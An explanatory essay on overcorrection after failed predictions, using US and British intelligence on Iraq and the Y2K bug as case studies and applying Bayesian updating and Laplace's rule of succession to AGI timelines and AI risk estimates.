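# Overcorrection after failed predictions and its effect on AI risk forecasts

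## What overcorrection means and how it can be shown

Overcorrection in forecasting means changing a view in the right direction after a failed prediction, but by more than the failure justifies. Someone who underestimated a danger may start to see it everywhere, and someone who predicted a technology too early may stop believing it will ever arrive. This matters for artificial intelligence because researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. People who forecast AI today know that record, and they may have learned the right amount from it, too little, or so much that they now underestimate AI progress. Underestimating progress can also make AI look safer than it is.

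Showing overcorrection requires more than finding that someone was wrong twice in opposite directions. American intelligence on Iraq is a good example to study because both errors appear in the agencies' written assessments, and official investigators later reviewed the files.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, but international inspectors found one after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium at once, including methods that Western experts thought obsolete. The former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack (2004) wrote in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that Iraq had been six to twenty-four months from a workable bomb in 1991.

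Eleven years later the agencies erred the other way. In October 2002 they issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's joint judgement. Most of them concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also judged that Iraq had biological weapons and up to 500 tons of chemical ones. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991. It found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

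Three sources suggest that the first error contributed to the second. Pollack writes that analysts concluded from 1991 that Iraq would go to any lengths for a bomb, that it was superb at deception, and that inspections could not be trusted. The presidential commission that reported on the failure in 2005 agreed that the 1991 discovery had a major influence on later assessments. It found that analysts had come to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding. The National Intelligence Council, which produced the estimate, later observed that some analysts had feared a repeat of the 1991 surprise in the months before the estimate.

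The dates weaken this link. If the shock of 1991 had been enough by itself, the nuclear estimate should have jumped in the early 1990s, and it didn't. Analysts suspected Iraq throughout the decade, but as late as December 2000 they wrote that it did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme. They changed their view because of a report in March 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they suited an 81-millimetre artillery rocket much better, and Iraq had declared rockets with tubes of the same size and material to inspectors in 1996. Army specialists nonetheless told the CIA that rockets were a very unlikely use, without having looked up the tolerances of the Iraqi rocket or of comparable American ones. The commission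 traced the nuclear misjudgement mainly to this episode.

The memory of 1991 seems to have lowered analysts' standard of proof, and poor technical work then supplied evidence that met it. But there is little sign that, without the tubes, the agencies would have changed the nuclear estimate when they did. The memory also didn't lead everyone to the same conclusion, since the State Department's intelligence bureau had the same history to draw on and dissented.

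RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) points to another possible cause, the permanent pressure on intelligence agencies never to miss a disaster. That pressure surely exists, but it also existed in 1990, when the agencies underestimated Iraq. Political pressure fits the timing better. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) divided the record into the years before 2002 and the period from then until the war, and Pollack relays complaints from intelligence officers whom Bush administration officials had bombarded with hostile questions. But he also notes that the belief in a revived programme went back to the Clinton years. The commission found no evidence that pressure had changed any judgement, although it described an environment that "did not encourage skepticism", as the Arms Control Association reported.

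Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had also been surprised in 1991, when inspections led it to move its date for a possible Iraqi bomb at least two years earlier. Yet the official British inquiry of 2004 praised the committee's later nuclear assessments as thorough and balanced. It found excessive suspicion in the chemical and biological assessments, where it detected an "over-reaction to previous errors" in which past underestimates had more influence than past overestimates. The committee had made both kinds of error. In November 1990 it briefly put Iraq's chemical stocks at 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes over the whole programme, a figure that inspectors could not fully verify, and that it had used most of this against Iran. An analyst who remembered only the nuclear surprise would have become more alarmed, when the full record was a reason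 to be less sure in both directions.

### Measuring a correction

Judging whether a correction was too large requires some idea of its size. Probability forecasts provide this because they attach a number to a stated event by a stated date, which words like "probably" don't do. The think tank CNAS (2017) argued that forecasts for policymakers should be numerical, probabilistic and continuously updated. The 2002 estimate gave "moderate confidence" instead of a number, and different readers could interpret that phrase quite differently.

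Numerical forecasts can also be checked for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events to which she gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so if she gives 70% to one event and it doesn't happen, that shows very little about her. A useful starting point for a numerical forecast is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. For Iraq, the natural base rate would have been how often a government that has hidden a weapons programme once does so again, but there are few such cases and no agreed way to pick them. Forecasts about new technologies have the same problem.

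With probabilities in hand, overcorrection comes down to three quantities:

- $p_0$, the forecast before the failure
- $p^*$, the forecast that the evidence then justified
- $p_1$, the forecast that the person actually made

The warranted correction is $p^* - p_0$, the difference between the warranted forecast and the original one. The forecast revision is $p_1 - p_0$, the change the person actually made. Overcorrection occurs when the two have the same sign and the revision is larger in magnitude. Undercorrection occurs when the revision has the same sign but is smaller in magnitude, or when it is zero.

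Suppose an engineer expects a working prototype of a new type of battery by 2020 and gives a 50% chance that the battery will be on sale by 2030. Suppose the prototype fails, and Bayes' rule for updating probabilities justifies lowering the 2030 forecast to 35%, but the engineer lowers it to 10%. The forecast should have dropped by 15 percentage points but dropped by 40, so the engineer overcorrected by 25 points. Lowering it to 45% would have been an undercorrection of 10 points.

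Percentage points can make large changes in small probabilities look minor, which will matter for estimates of catastrophe. A fall from 2% to 0.2% is less than two points, yet it makes the event ten times less likely. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, show this better. In the battery example, the evidence justified cutting the odds by a factor of about 1.9, but the engineer cut them by a factor of 9.

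By this definition, whether a forecast is an overcorrection depends on the evidence, not the outcome. If no battery goes on sale by 2030, the answer of 10% will look shrewd but will still have been an overcorrection. A forecast can also be wrong without being an overcorrection, which complicates the Iraq case. The political scientist Richard Betts, whose book was reviewed in The American Interest (2007), called the 2002 estimate the proper one to make from the evidence available at the time. Bruce Blair of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure*, similarly used Bayes' rule to argue that a strong initial presumption of guilt was understandable given Iraq's history. Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails*, also treats active weapons programmes as the most sensible reading of Iraq's past behaviour. If they are right, the agencies were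 badly wrong in 2002 without having overcorrected.

The commission accepted this defence only in part. It considered the suspicion a reasonable starting hypothesis but objected to how it hardened. In twelve years the agencies had not produced one analysis of the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. They should have given that possibility some probability, even if only as a minority view. The evidence probably justified suspecting Iraq, but with much less confidence than the agencies expressed, particularly about its chemical and biological weapons. If so, the agencies overcorrected in 2002 by being too certain, though nobody can now calculate by how much.

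### Beliefs, policies and audiences

People use "overcorrection" for at least three things. One is a forecaster's belief moving too far, which is the sense defined above. Another is an institution's policy moving too far, as when an agency sets off alarms more readily or a ministry buys too much protection. The third is an audience ignoring later warnings because an earlier one came to nothing. Each can happen without the others, and each requires different evidence.

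A change of policy is a poor guide to belief because policy also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A general who sends troops into Iraq in chemical protection suits may think chemical weapons unlikely and still be right to issue the suits. Policy can also change to avoid blame. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics punish intelligence agencies for false alarms and for missed threats in turn. An agency criticised this way has reason to change what it publishes even if none of its analysts has changed their mind. Something like this happened at the Department of Energy. Its experts rejected the CIA's reading of the aluminium tubes, yet the department endorsed the wider conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, a department analyst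 told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

Worst-case assumptions made for planning can later be mistaken for best estimates. In 1990 and 1991, British analysts sensibly calculated worst-case figures for Iraq's chemical stocks so that commanders could plan for them. After May 1991, the Joint Intelligence Committee stopped stating that the figures were worst cases. The inquiry saw a risk that later readers had taken them for best estimates and tested Iraq's declarations against them, in which case even an honest declaration would have looked too low.

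Audiences can also overcorrect, even when the forecaster has done everything right. In 1976, the United States ran a mass vaccination campaign against a swine flu pandemic that never came. People who lived through it had some reason to trust the next warning less, but whether they trusted it too little depends on how good that warning was. A survey that finds low trust in forecasters can't show that this trust is too low, or that the forecasters have changed their views.

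### AI timelines and AI risk estimates

Most of the AI forecasts discussed here concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. Surveys define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can shift respondents' answers by decades. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as an even chance of AGI by 2045. An AI risk estimate is a forecast of the chance that AI causes a stated catastrophe by a stated date, such as a 3% chance that it kills most people by 2100.

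Timelines and risk estimates are connected, since AI that doesn't exist by 2100 can't kill anyone by then, but they are forecasts of different things. Someone can expect AI twenty years sooner than before and keep the same risk estimate because they also expect better safety methods. The long record of failed AI predictions is mostly about timelines, and applying it to risk takes an extra step that can introduce another error.

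Some of the forecasts come from AI researchers and others from superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments mostly ask short-range political and economic questions, so good calibration there is encouraging but doesn't directly test a forecast about 2100. Both groups can argue that a present forecast deserves less belief because similar earlier ones failed. This track-record argument is often a good one, but people overcorrect when they give it too much weight.

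### Four checks, and the trouble with hindsight

Anyone who suspects that a forecaster has overcorrected needs to answer four questions, in this order:

1. Did the earlier prediction fail?
2. How large a correction did the failure warrant?
3. How large a correction did the forecaster make?
4. Did the failure cause it?

The order matters because each answer depends on the ones before it. If the prediction didn't fail, there was nothing to correct, and without a figure for how much correction was warranted, nobody can call the actual correction excessive. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning it, interferes with every step.

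Showing overcorrection starts with establishing what was predicted, including the conditions, because people remember the bare claim and forget them. The November 1990 judgement was literally correct, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but that was because of the war, bombing and inspections that followed. The judgement was wrong about where Iraq was heading if left alone. The 2002 forecast that Iraq would have a bomb within the decade was also conditional, and the invasion removed the condition after five months. Investigators could still test the claim that Iraq was already rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they did.

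The warranted correction is even harder to determine, because everyone who tries now knows what turned out to be true. The rocket explanation for the tubes looks obvious to a reader who already knows it was right. The remedy is to reconstruct the evidence available at the time, including the bad sources, and ask which of their faults someone could have found then. For example, the main source on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories, an informant code-named Curveball, was a fabricator. Analysts could not have known that for certain in 2002, but some CIA officers already doubted him, and their senior managers did not pass those doubts on to policymakers.

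Dated, written forecasts are much better evidence of the actual correction than memory, which is unreliable. The Iraq record is unusually good because both governments kept their assessments. Pollack's account is valuable on what analysts were thinking, but he wrote it after the weapons had not been found, and he had published a book in 2002 that argued for invading Iraq. Most AI forecasters have left thinner records than the agencies did, and if a researcher asks them years later what they used to believe, their recollections may have shifted towards their present views.

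To show overcorrection, one needs evidence that the first error caused the second. Two errors in opposite directions aren't enough, because if errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, half of all successive pairs would fit that pattern by chance. Statements made before the second error can help establish a link. The Los Angeles Times, in *Why the U.S. Didn’t Know*, reported that CIA director Robert Gates admitted to Congress in 1992 that the agencies had badly misread Iraq's intentions before the invasion of Kuwait, so the embarrassment over Iraq was on record ten years before the second failure. That shows a motive for overcorrecting. Showing an effect would require a comparison with analysts who faced the same evidence in 2002 without the memory of 1991, and there were hardly any. According to Pollack, the intelligence services of Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain,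 China and France held views similar to the American one. Some of them had also been surprised in 1991.

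## Deciding whether a prediction failed: the Y2K bug

The Y2K bug was a fault in the way many computers stored dates. In the late 1990s, engineers and governments warned that it could cause serious failures at the start of 2000. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the date passed with only minor trouble. Many people concluded that the warning had been wrong, but the lack of serious failures isn't enough to show this, because the main warning was about what would happen without repairs.

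### The fault and the forecasts

From the 1960s, programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so that 1998 became 98. Their programs treated every year as part of the 1900s, which worked until a calculation involved dates on both sides of 2000. A bank card that expired in 2000 could look as if it had expired in 1900, and a program working out the age in 2000 of someone born in 1960 could get minus 60 instead of 40. Some faults appeared years earlier. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because she was born in "88".

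Programmers had two main ways to repair software. They could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but costly. Or they could have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, which was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Embedded systems, the chips built into lifts, factory machinery and medical equipment, were harder to deal with because owners often didn't know which ones kept a date.

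The technical warning was conditional. Unrepaired systems would fail, and if enough failed at once, they would disrupt banking, government and perhaps electricity. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national repair efforts under UN auspices, still said after the event that the bug, "left unaddressed", would have significantly disrupted everyday life.

People who forecast social collapse, or "the end of the world as we know it", expected it to come despite the repairs, and some of them stored food and water. Officials and consultants also predicted trouble for countries that had started repairs late. In November 1999 a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury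 couldn't see why anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks, and it thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence.

Few forecasters gave numbers, but the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson did at a seminar in July 1998, and he recorded them in *The Millennium Bug* (1999). He put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours, at about 5%. He gave 15% to lesser disruption, 60% to indirect disruption from business failures abroad, and 20% to no measurable economic damage.

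### The cost and the outcome

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor. Some of this money paid for new equipment that firms would have bought a few years later anyway.

Hundreds of things did go wrong. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware, $50 million of Medicare payments that arrived a day late, and minor faults in the non-safety systems of seven nuclear plants. The Pentagon lost its ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas attributes to a botched repair. At a conference in late January 2000, managers of Y2K programmes estimated that 80% of failures were insignificant,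 16% caused brief interruptions and 4% caused significant ones (Umpleby, 2001, *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*).

Counts of Y2K failures are probably too low, since nobody had much reason to publicise their own. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. But nobody could have hidden a national power failure or a banking collapse.

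In the worst case Thomas describes, a computer system used in nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and the hospitals told some women at high risk that they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

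### Averted harm or false alarm

When people take precautions after a warning and little happens, either the precautions averted the harm or the warning was a false alarm and the harm would not have come anyway. What happened to people who took few precautions can show which explanation is right.

The economist John Quiggin, who had been a public sceptic before 2000, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. His evidence was that Italy, much of Eastern Europe and millions of small firms had done little to prepare, yet had no serious trouble. He thought the best policy for most systems would have been "fix on failure", which means repairing faults once they appear. He accepted that a few critical systems that had to run continuously needed work in advance.

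Italy is his best example, because it was a rich country with many computers. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Italy still made a substantial repair effort, however. Umpleby reports that when Italy's coordinator finally contacted the main utilities, they said they had already fixed the problem, apparently because multinational companies had been working with them. Thomas cites estimates that Italy spent $97 per telephone line on Y2K in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. The full gap was probably wider, since most American spending came before 1999.

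Russia is a weaker comparison because American and European organisations helped its engineers repair essential equipment, and operators ran some power stations by hand. Anderson had heard that South Korean firms were doing nothing while British companies with similar equipment spent hundreds of millions of pounds. He remarked that they "could not both be right". About 900 South Korean families lost their heating, and a court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. Sceptics had expected nuisances like these. But Anderson was repeating what his contacts had told him before the rollover, and Korean firms may have done more by the end of 1999.

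The clearest evidence comes from systems that nobody had repaired. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) describes several. Gambia's income tax system didn't work, and staff went back to manual methods. A power station in Kazakhstan had no money to replace its computers, so its operators controlled 250 devices on each generating unit by hand. The engineers were right that such systems would fail but less accurate about the consequences, because people coped. Britain's tax authority or a large American bank probably could not have coped in the same way, since both depended much more on their computers.

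Small firms fit Quiggin's argument best. Surveys cited by the Senate committee found computer failures in about 5% of private firms in Britain and malfunctions in more than 15% of small businesses in France, and most of these firms evidently kept operating. Before January 1, 2000, over 70% of American companies had told surveyors that they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin reasonably concluded from this that waiting to fix systems until they failed had worked.

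Anderson reached a similar view before the outcome was known, so hindsight can't explain it. He sat on the committee that surveyed more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge University. The committee found plenty of faulty equipment, but none of the faults would have seriously harmed the university's operations if everyone had ignored them until January. Anderson's assessment excluded equipment for which the manufacturers had supplied patches, which included all the expensive machines.

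### Would waiting have worked for everyone?

Those patches are the main difficulty with the comparison. It resembles a medical trial in which the untreated group accidentally received the treatment, because a supplier who corrected a product for a cautious American customer usually corrected it for everyone else. Late starters also learned where to look from the first engineers, who had to test everything because nobody knew which devices in a power station or telephone exchange might fail. Those tests showed that serious faults were confined to a few types of equipment. Repairs to mainframe software cost $1 to $2 per line in 1996, and experts expected the price to pass $4, but better tools brought it down to a few cents.

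For example, an aluminium plant's control system shut down on 31 December 1996 because it could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and the shutdown damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and overrode the system by hand. An observer who saw only the Tasmanian plant might have concluded that the fault was harmless.

Quiggin had two answers to the argument about late starters. He wrote that if safety required checking vast numbers of devices, countries that skipped the checking should have suffered anyway, and that if waiting worked for Italy, Australia should have waited too. The first answer shows that early accounts exaggerated how much checking was necessary. The second overlooks that any one country could wait, but not all of them, because someone had to find the faults and write the patches. It also relies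 on a fall in repair costs that experts had not expected.

Thomas lists faults that engineers found in advance, which show what waiting might have risked. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear plant set its computers to 1 January 2000 as a test, and the reactor shut down. About 10% of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, so he has an interest in the work being seen as worthwhile, and several of his examples come from press reports or his own colleagues. But the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that about 35% of the vulnerable systems at the Ministry of Defence needed fixing.

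A list of faults doesn't show how much damage they would have done. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found 83 that used dates, of which only about three had a problem with the year 2000. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in Communications of the ACM, nevertheless said that 99% of the repair money was well spent, but this was a guess, given without data.

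The two sides disagree most about large systems that don't have to run every second, such as those for tax, payroll and billing. Quiggin would have repaired most of these only after they failed. But when Thomas asked 60 IT directors from one large British company whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, none was confident that they could. Repairs after a failure would have been slow in such a company, particularly if thousands of others had needed the same programmers in the same week. The British government estimated that a failure of its tax systems could have cost up to ten times the £30 million it spent on preventing one. It was defending its own budget, but even a much smaller loss would have justified the repairs.

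### A verdict on each prediction

| Prediction | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems would mishandle dates | No repairs | Correct |
| 2–3% of embedded chips would fail | No repairs | Wrong: tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001% |
| Failures would seriously disrupt essential services | No repairs anywhere | Untested; plausible for payments and tax, weaker for electricity |
| Late starters such as Italy and Russia would suffer severe disruption | Their preparations in 1999 | Wrong |
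| Small firms would fail in large numbers | Most do little | Wrong |
| Society would collapse | None | Wrong |

Unusually, engineers could test the forecast about embedded chips before the date arrived. The rate they found was at least 2,000 times lower than the one the Senate committee had heard a year earlier. For electricity, this finding mattered more than anything that happened at midnight. The international centre added that a "failure" of an embedded system often meant only that operators got wrong management information while the service carried on.

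Y2K was partly averted harm and partly a false alarm. Repairs to large financial and administrative systems probably prevented serious trouble, but much of the checking of minor equipment and small businesses probably prevented very little. Nobody can say how the $300 billion to $500 billion spent on Y2K divides between the two, because governments never properly evaluated the spending. Australia's official account of its estimated A$12 billion programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

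### Did people overcorrect afterwards?

The evidence offered for the usual claim that Y2K taught the public to ignore experts is anecdotal. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, observed that climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K effort, then started to cite it as a false alarm within weeks of 1 January 2000. Thomas has noticed the same habit, The Conversation reports it among anti-vaccination activists, and others bring Y2K into arguments about AI. These examples show that people use Y2K as an argument, but not that it lowered anyone's trust. Someone who already rejected climate science may have found it a convenient example. None of these writers offers a survey of trust before and after 2000, or any other measurement.

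The year 2038 problem provides another test. Many computers store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds since 1 January 1970, which will run out in January 2038. If Y2K had caused engineers to overcorrect, they might be neglecting this problem. The Senate committee expected the reverse, because publicity about Y2K had made people more aware of other risky dates. The Conversation describes Unix programmers as well aware of the problem. A reader who commented on Quiggin in *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the date, was already modifying embedded systems to cope with it. This evidence is slight, but it doesn't suggest neglect.

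The evidence of an effect on spending is no better. Thomas complains that companies still put cost and speed ahead of sound software design, perhaps because the Y2K repairs worked so well. But companies did this before 2000 too, so he is describing a failure to learn rather than an overcorrection.

Quiggin writes in the later essay that hardly anyone involved seems to have changed their mind. If he is right, the professionals undercorrected. The evidence on embedded chips and late starters should have made them less confident about similar warnings, even if they were right to repair the large systems.

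### A checklist for grading predictions

The same five questions apply to any prediction, and it is best to answer them in writing before looking at the outcome.

1. Event: what exactly did the forecaster say would happen? "Computers will fail" and "society will collapse" need separate grades.
2. Date: by when? Many Y2K faults appeared before 1 January 2000, and the one in the hospitals took months to surface.
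3. Probability: how likely did the forecaster say it was? The Communications of the ACM column mocked experts who had given a 10% chance of catastrophe, but a quiet outcome is what such a forecast implies nine times out of ten.
4. Condition: what did the forecast assume that people would do, and did they do it? If they didn't, the outcome can't directly refute it.
5. Comparison group: who faced the same danger without the precautions, and did they benefit from anyone else's?

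## How far a failed prediction should move the next forecast

How far a forecaster should correct after a failed prediction depends on how confident they were in it. If no disaster happens, that is little evidence against a forecaster who gave disaster a 10% chance, but much stronger evidence against one who gave it 90%. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate the difference.

### One false alarm

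Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. To compare two models of the world, A and B, multiply the old odds between them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable A made the outcome divided by how probable B made it:

$$\text{new odds of A against B} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{outcome if A is right})}{P(\text{outcome if B is right})}$$

Suppose two hydrologists advise a town on a river. The warner puts the chance of a serious flood at 10% each winter, and the sceptic puts it at 1%. The town considers the two models equally likely to be right, so its own forecast is the average, 5.5%. Then a winter passes without a flood. The chance of a flood-free winter was 90% under the warner's model and 99% under the sceptic's, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Starting from even odds, this lowers the probability that the warner's model is right to about 48%. The town's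 forecast for next winter should therefore fall from 5.5% to 5.3%. If the town instead dismisses the warner and adopts the sceptic's 1%, its correction is about twenty times too large.

If the warner had instead said 90% and the sceptic 10%, the likelihood ratio for a quiet winter would be 0.10/0.90, or one ninth. The probability that the warner's model is right would fall from 50% to 10%, and the town's forecast should drop from 50% to 18%. In this case, the town is more likely to change its forecast too little than too much.

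A cautious warner can lose credibility only slowly. It would take about 23 quiet winters to lower the probability of the 10% model as far as one quiet winter lowers that of the 90% model. But a single flood would raise the probability of the 10% model from 50% to 91%, because the sceptic thought a flood ten times less likely.

I assumed even odds only for convenience. If the town had started with four times as much trust in the warner as in the sceptic, one quiet winter would lower its trust in the 10% model from 80% to 78%, and its trust in the 90% model from 80% to 31%. Two people who start with different levels of trust can therefore see the same failure, update correctly, and still disagree.

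The likelihood ratio also has to account for what people did about the warning. If Y2K warners and sceptics both expected little trouble from repaired systems, the ratio for a quiet New Year was close to 1 wherever engineers had made the repairs.

The same event can be weak evidence against one part of a forecast and strong evidence against another. Ross Anderson gave a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain from Y2K. If his model starts at even odds with that of a sceptic who gave it no chance, a quiet New Year lowers the probability that Anderson's model is right from 50% to 49%. But he gave only a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. If there was none, and a sceptic had given that outcome 80%, the probability falls from 50% to 20%.

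A failed prediction should affect the next forecast only to the extent that both rely on the same model. If a hydrologist's warning failed because her river gauge was faulty, that is no reason to doubt a colleague who uses satellite data. If ten hydrologists relied on the same faulty gauge, their ten wrong forecasts count as roughly one piece of evidence.

### When precautions still make sense

The town also has to decide whether to hire flood barriers again. Suppose they cost £2 million a winter and would prevent £100 million of damage. Hiring them makes sense if the expected damage they prevent is greater than their cost, which means acting when

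$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a flood, $C$ the cost of the precaution and $L$ the loss it prevents. The threshold here is 2%. After one quiet winter the town's forecast is 5.3%, so £2 million buys an expected saving of £5.3 million, and the town should hire the barriers again. With these numbers it should keep hiring them until 22 quiet winters have passed in a row, when the forecast finally drops just below 2%. Residents might well complain about 22 false alarms, but each decision would have been right at the time.

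The answer can reverse when the precaution is more expensive. If the barriers cost £30 million, the threshold is 30%. In the town where the warning was 90%, the forecast falls from 50% to 18% after the quiet winter. That is below the threshold, so the town should stop paying for the barriers.

The same rule applies to the British government's Y2K spending. The government spent £30 million repairing tax systems whose failure could have cost up to ten times as much. If failure would have cost the full ten times, the repairs were worthwhile if the chance of failure without them was above 10%.

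The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates of $C$ and $L$. $C$ has to include side effects, such as injuries from a vaccine, and any loss of trust that makes people ignore a later warning. $L$ should include only the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent. A town that could not survive a flood might also reasonably take precautions when its forecast is below the threshold. An agency that keeps taking precautions after a false alarm may have lowered its forecast by the right amount, with the new forecast still above the threshold.

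### Repeated missed deadlines

AI forecasting has failed in a different way. People have repeatedly predicted AGI by dates that then passed without it, but there was no single year in which it should have arrived. The simplest way to treat such a record is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

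Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before any trials every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is $1/(n+2)$. To find the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials, multiply the chances of failure together and subtract the product from 1. Most of the terms cancel:

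$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\cdots\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 years of trying by 2026. With one trial per year, the chance of AGI in the next 20 years is 20/91, or about 22%. The same rule gave 28% in 2006, after 50 years. Two more decades of failure lowered the 20-year forecast by only six percentage points, and one more year would lower it by about a quarter of a point.

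The formula doesn't include the number of people who made wrong predictions. If fifty researchers had predicted AGI by 1985, their failure would be a reason to distrust whatever method they shared, but it would not add any years to the count.

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success before any trials have taken place. This is a serious flaw when forecasting AGI, and Davidson (2021) tried to fix it in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Someone applying the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and 95% within twenty. Nobody should have believed those estimates, and much of the later fall to 22% only corrects them.

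Davidson solved this by choosing the first-trial probability from comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year. If the first-trial probability is $1/X$, his preferred version of the rule gives a chance of $m/(X+n+m-1)$ of at least one success in the next $m$ trials after $n$ failures. Laplace's rule is the case where $X$ is 2. The table applies this formula to a 20-year forecast made at the start and again after 70 years of failure.

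| First-trial probability | 20-year forecast at the start | After 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 95% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The same 70 years justify a very large correction in the first row and almost none in the last. This matters for the track-record argument because if someone now uses this kind of reasoning to give AGI a 2% chance within 20 years, that number comes almost entirely from a belief that AGI was always likely to take about a thousand years, and very little from the failures since 1956. Davidson also concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low forecast.

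Each of these rows is only a starting point for a forecast. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can already do and how far they still have to go, leaving forecasters to add it. In 2026 that evidence matters much more than the choice between 5% and 11%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is also an odd unit for a trial. A handful of people worked on AI in 1960 with computers far weaker than a modern phone, and it seems wrong to count that year as heavily as one in the 2020s. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions. In one, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI. In the other, it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems.

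Suppose the computing power used for the largest systems doubled 35 times in the first 70 years and will double another 20 times in the next 20. If each doubling is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20/56, or 36%, chance of success in those 20 years. Counting each year as a trial gives 22%, because the coming trials are then a smaller share of the total. If growth slows and there are only five more doublings, the 36% drops to 12%. A forecaster who counts doublings should therefore care more about whether investment continues than about how many deadlines have passed.

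Davidson's central estimates in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power, assuming that recent growth would continue. With a high first-trial probability, the estimate based on research effort rose from 15% to 25% if serious work was assumed to have begun only in 2000, because the failures of earlier decades were then no longer counted.

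To combine the clocks, Davidson gave each a starting weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI never happens. He then used Bayes' rule to shift weight away from the assumptions that made the lack of AGI by 2020 most surprising. The combined forecast was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He chose the weights by intuition, so the range is more informative than the 8%. Calculating how missed deadlines affect a forecast requires judgements like these, and careful people can disagree about them.

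### How people react to evidence

Experiments have tested whether people change their beliefs by the right amount. In the standard design, participants see a ball or card drawn from one of two containers with known contents and estimate how likely it is to have come from each. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. The economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed these experiments in 2019 and found that people mostly change their beliefs too little, and that the shortfall grows as the evidence gets stronger.

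Studies of real forecasts seem to contradict this. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that overreaction is more common than underreaction in surveys of professional forecasts for the economy and financial markets, particularly at long horizons.

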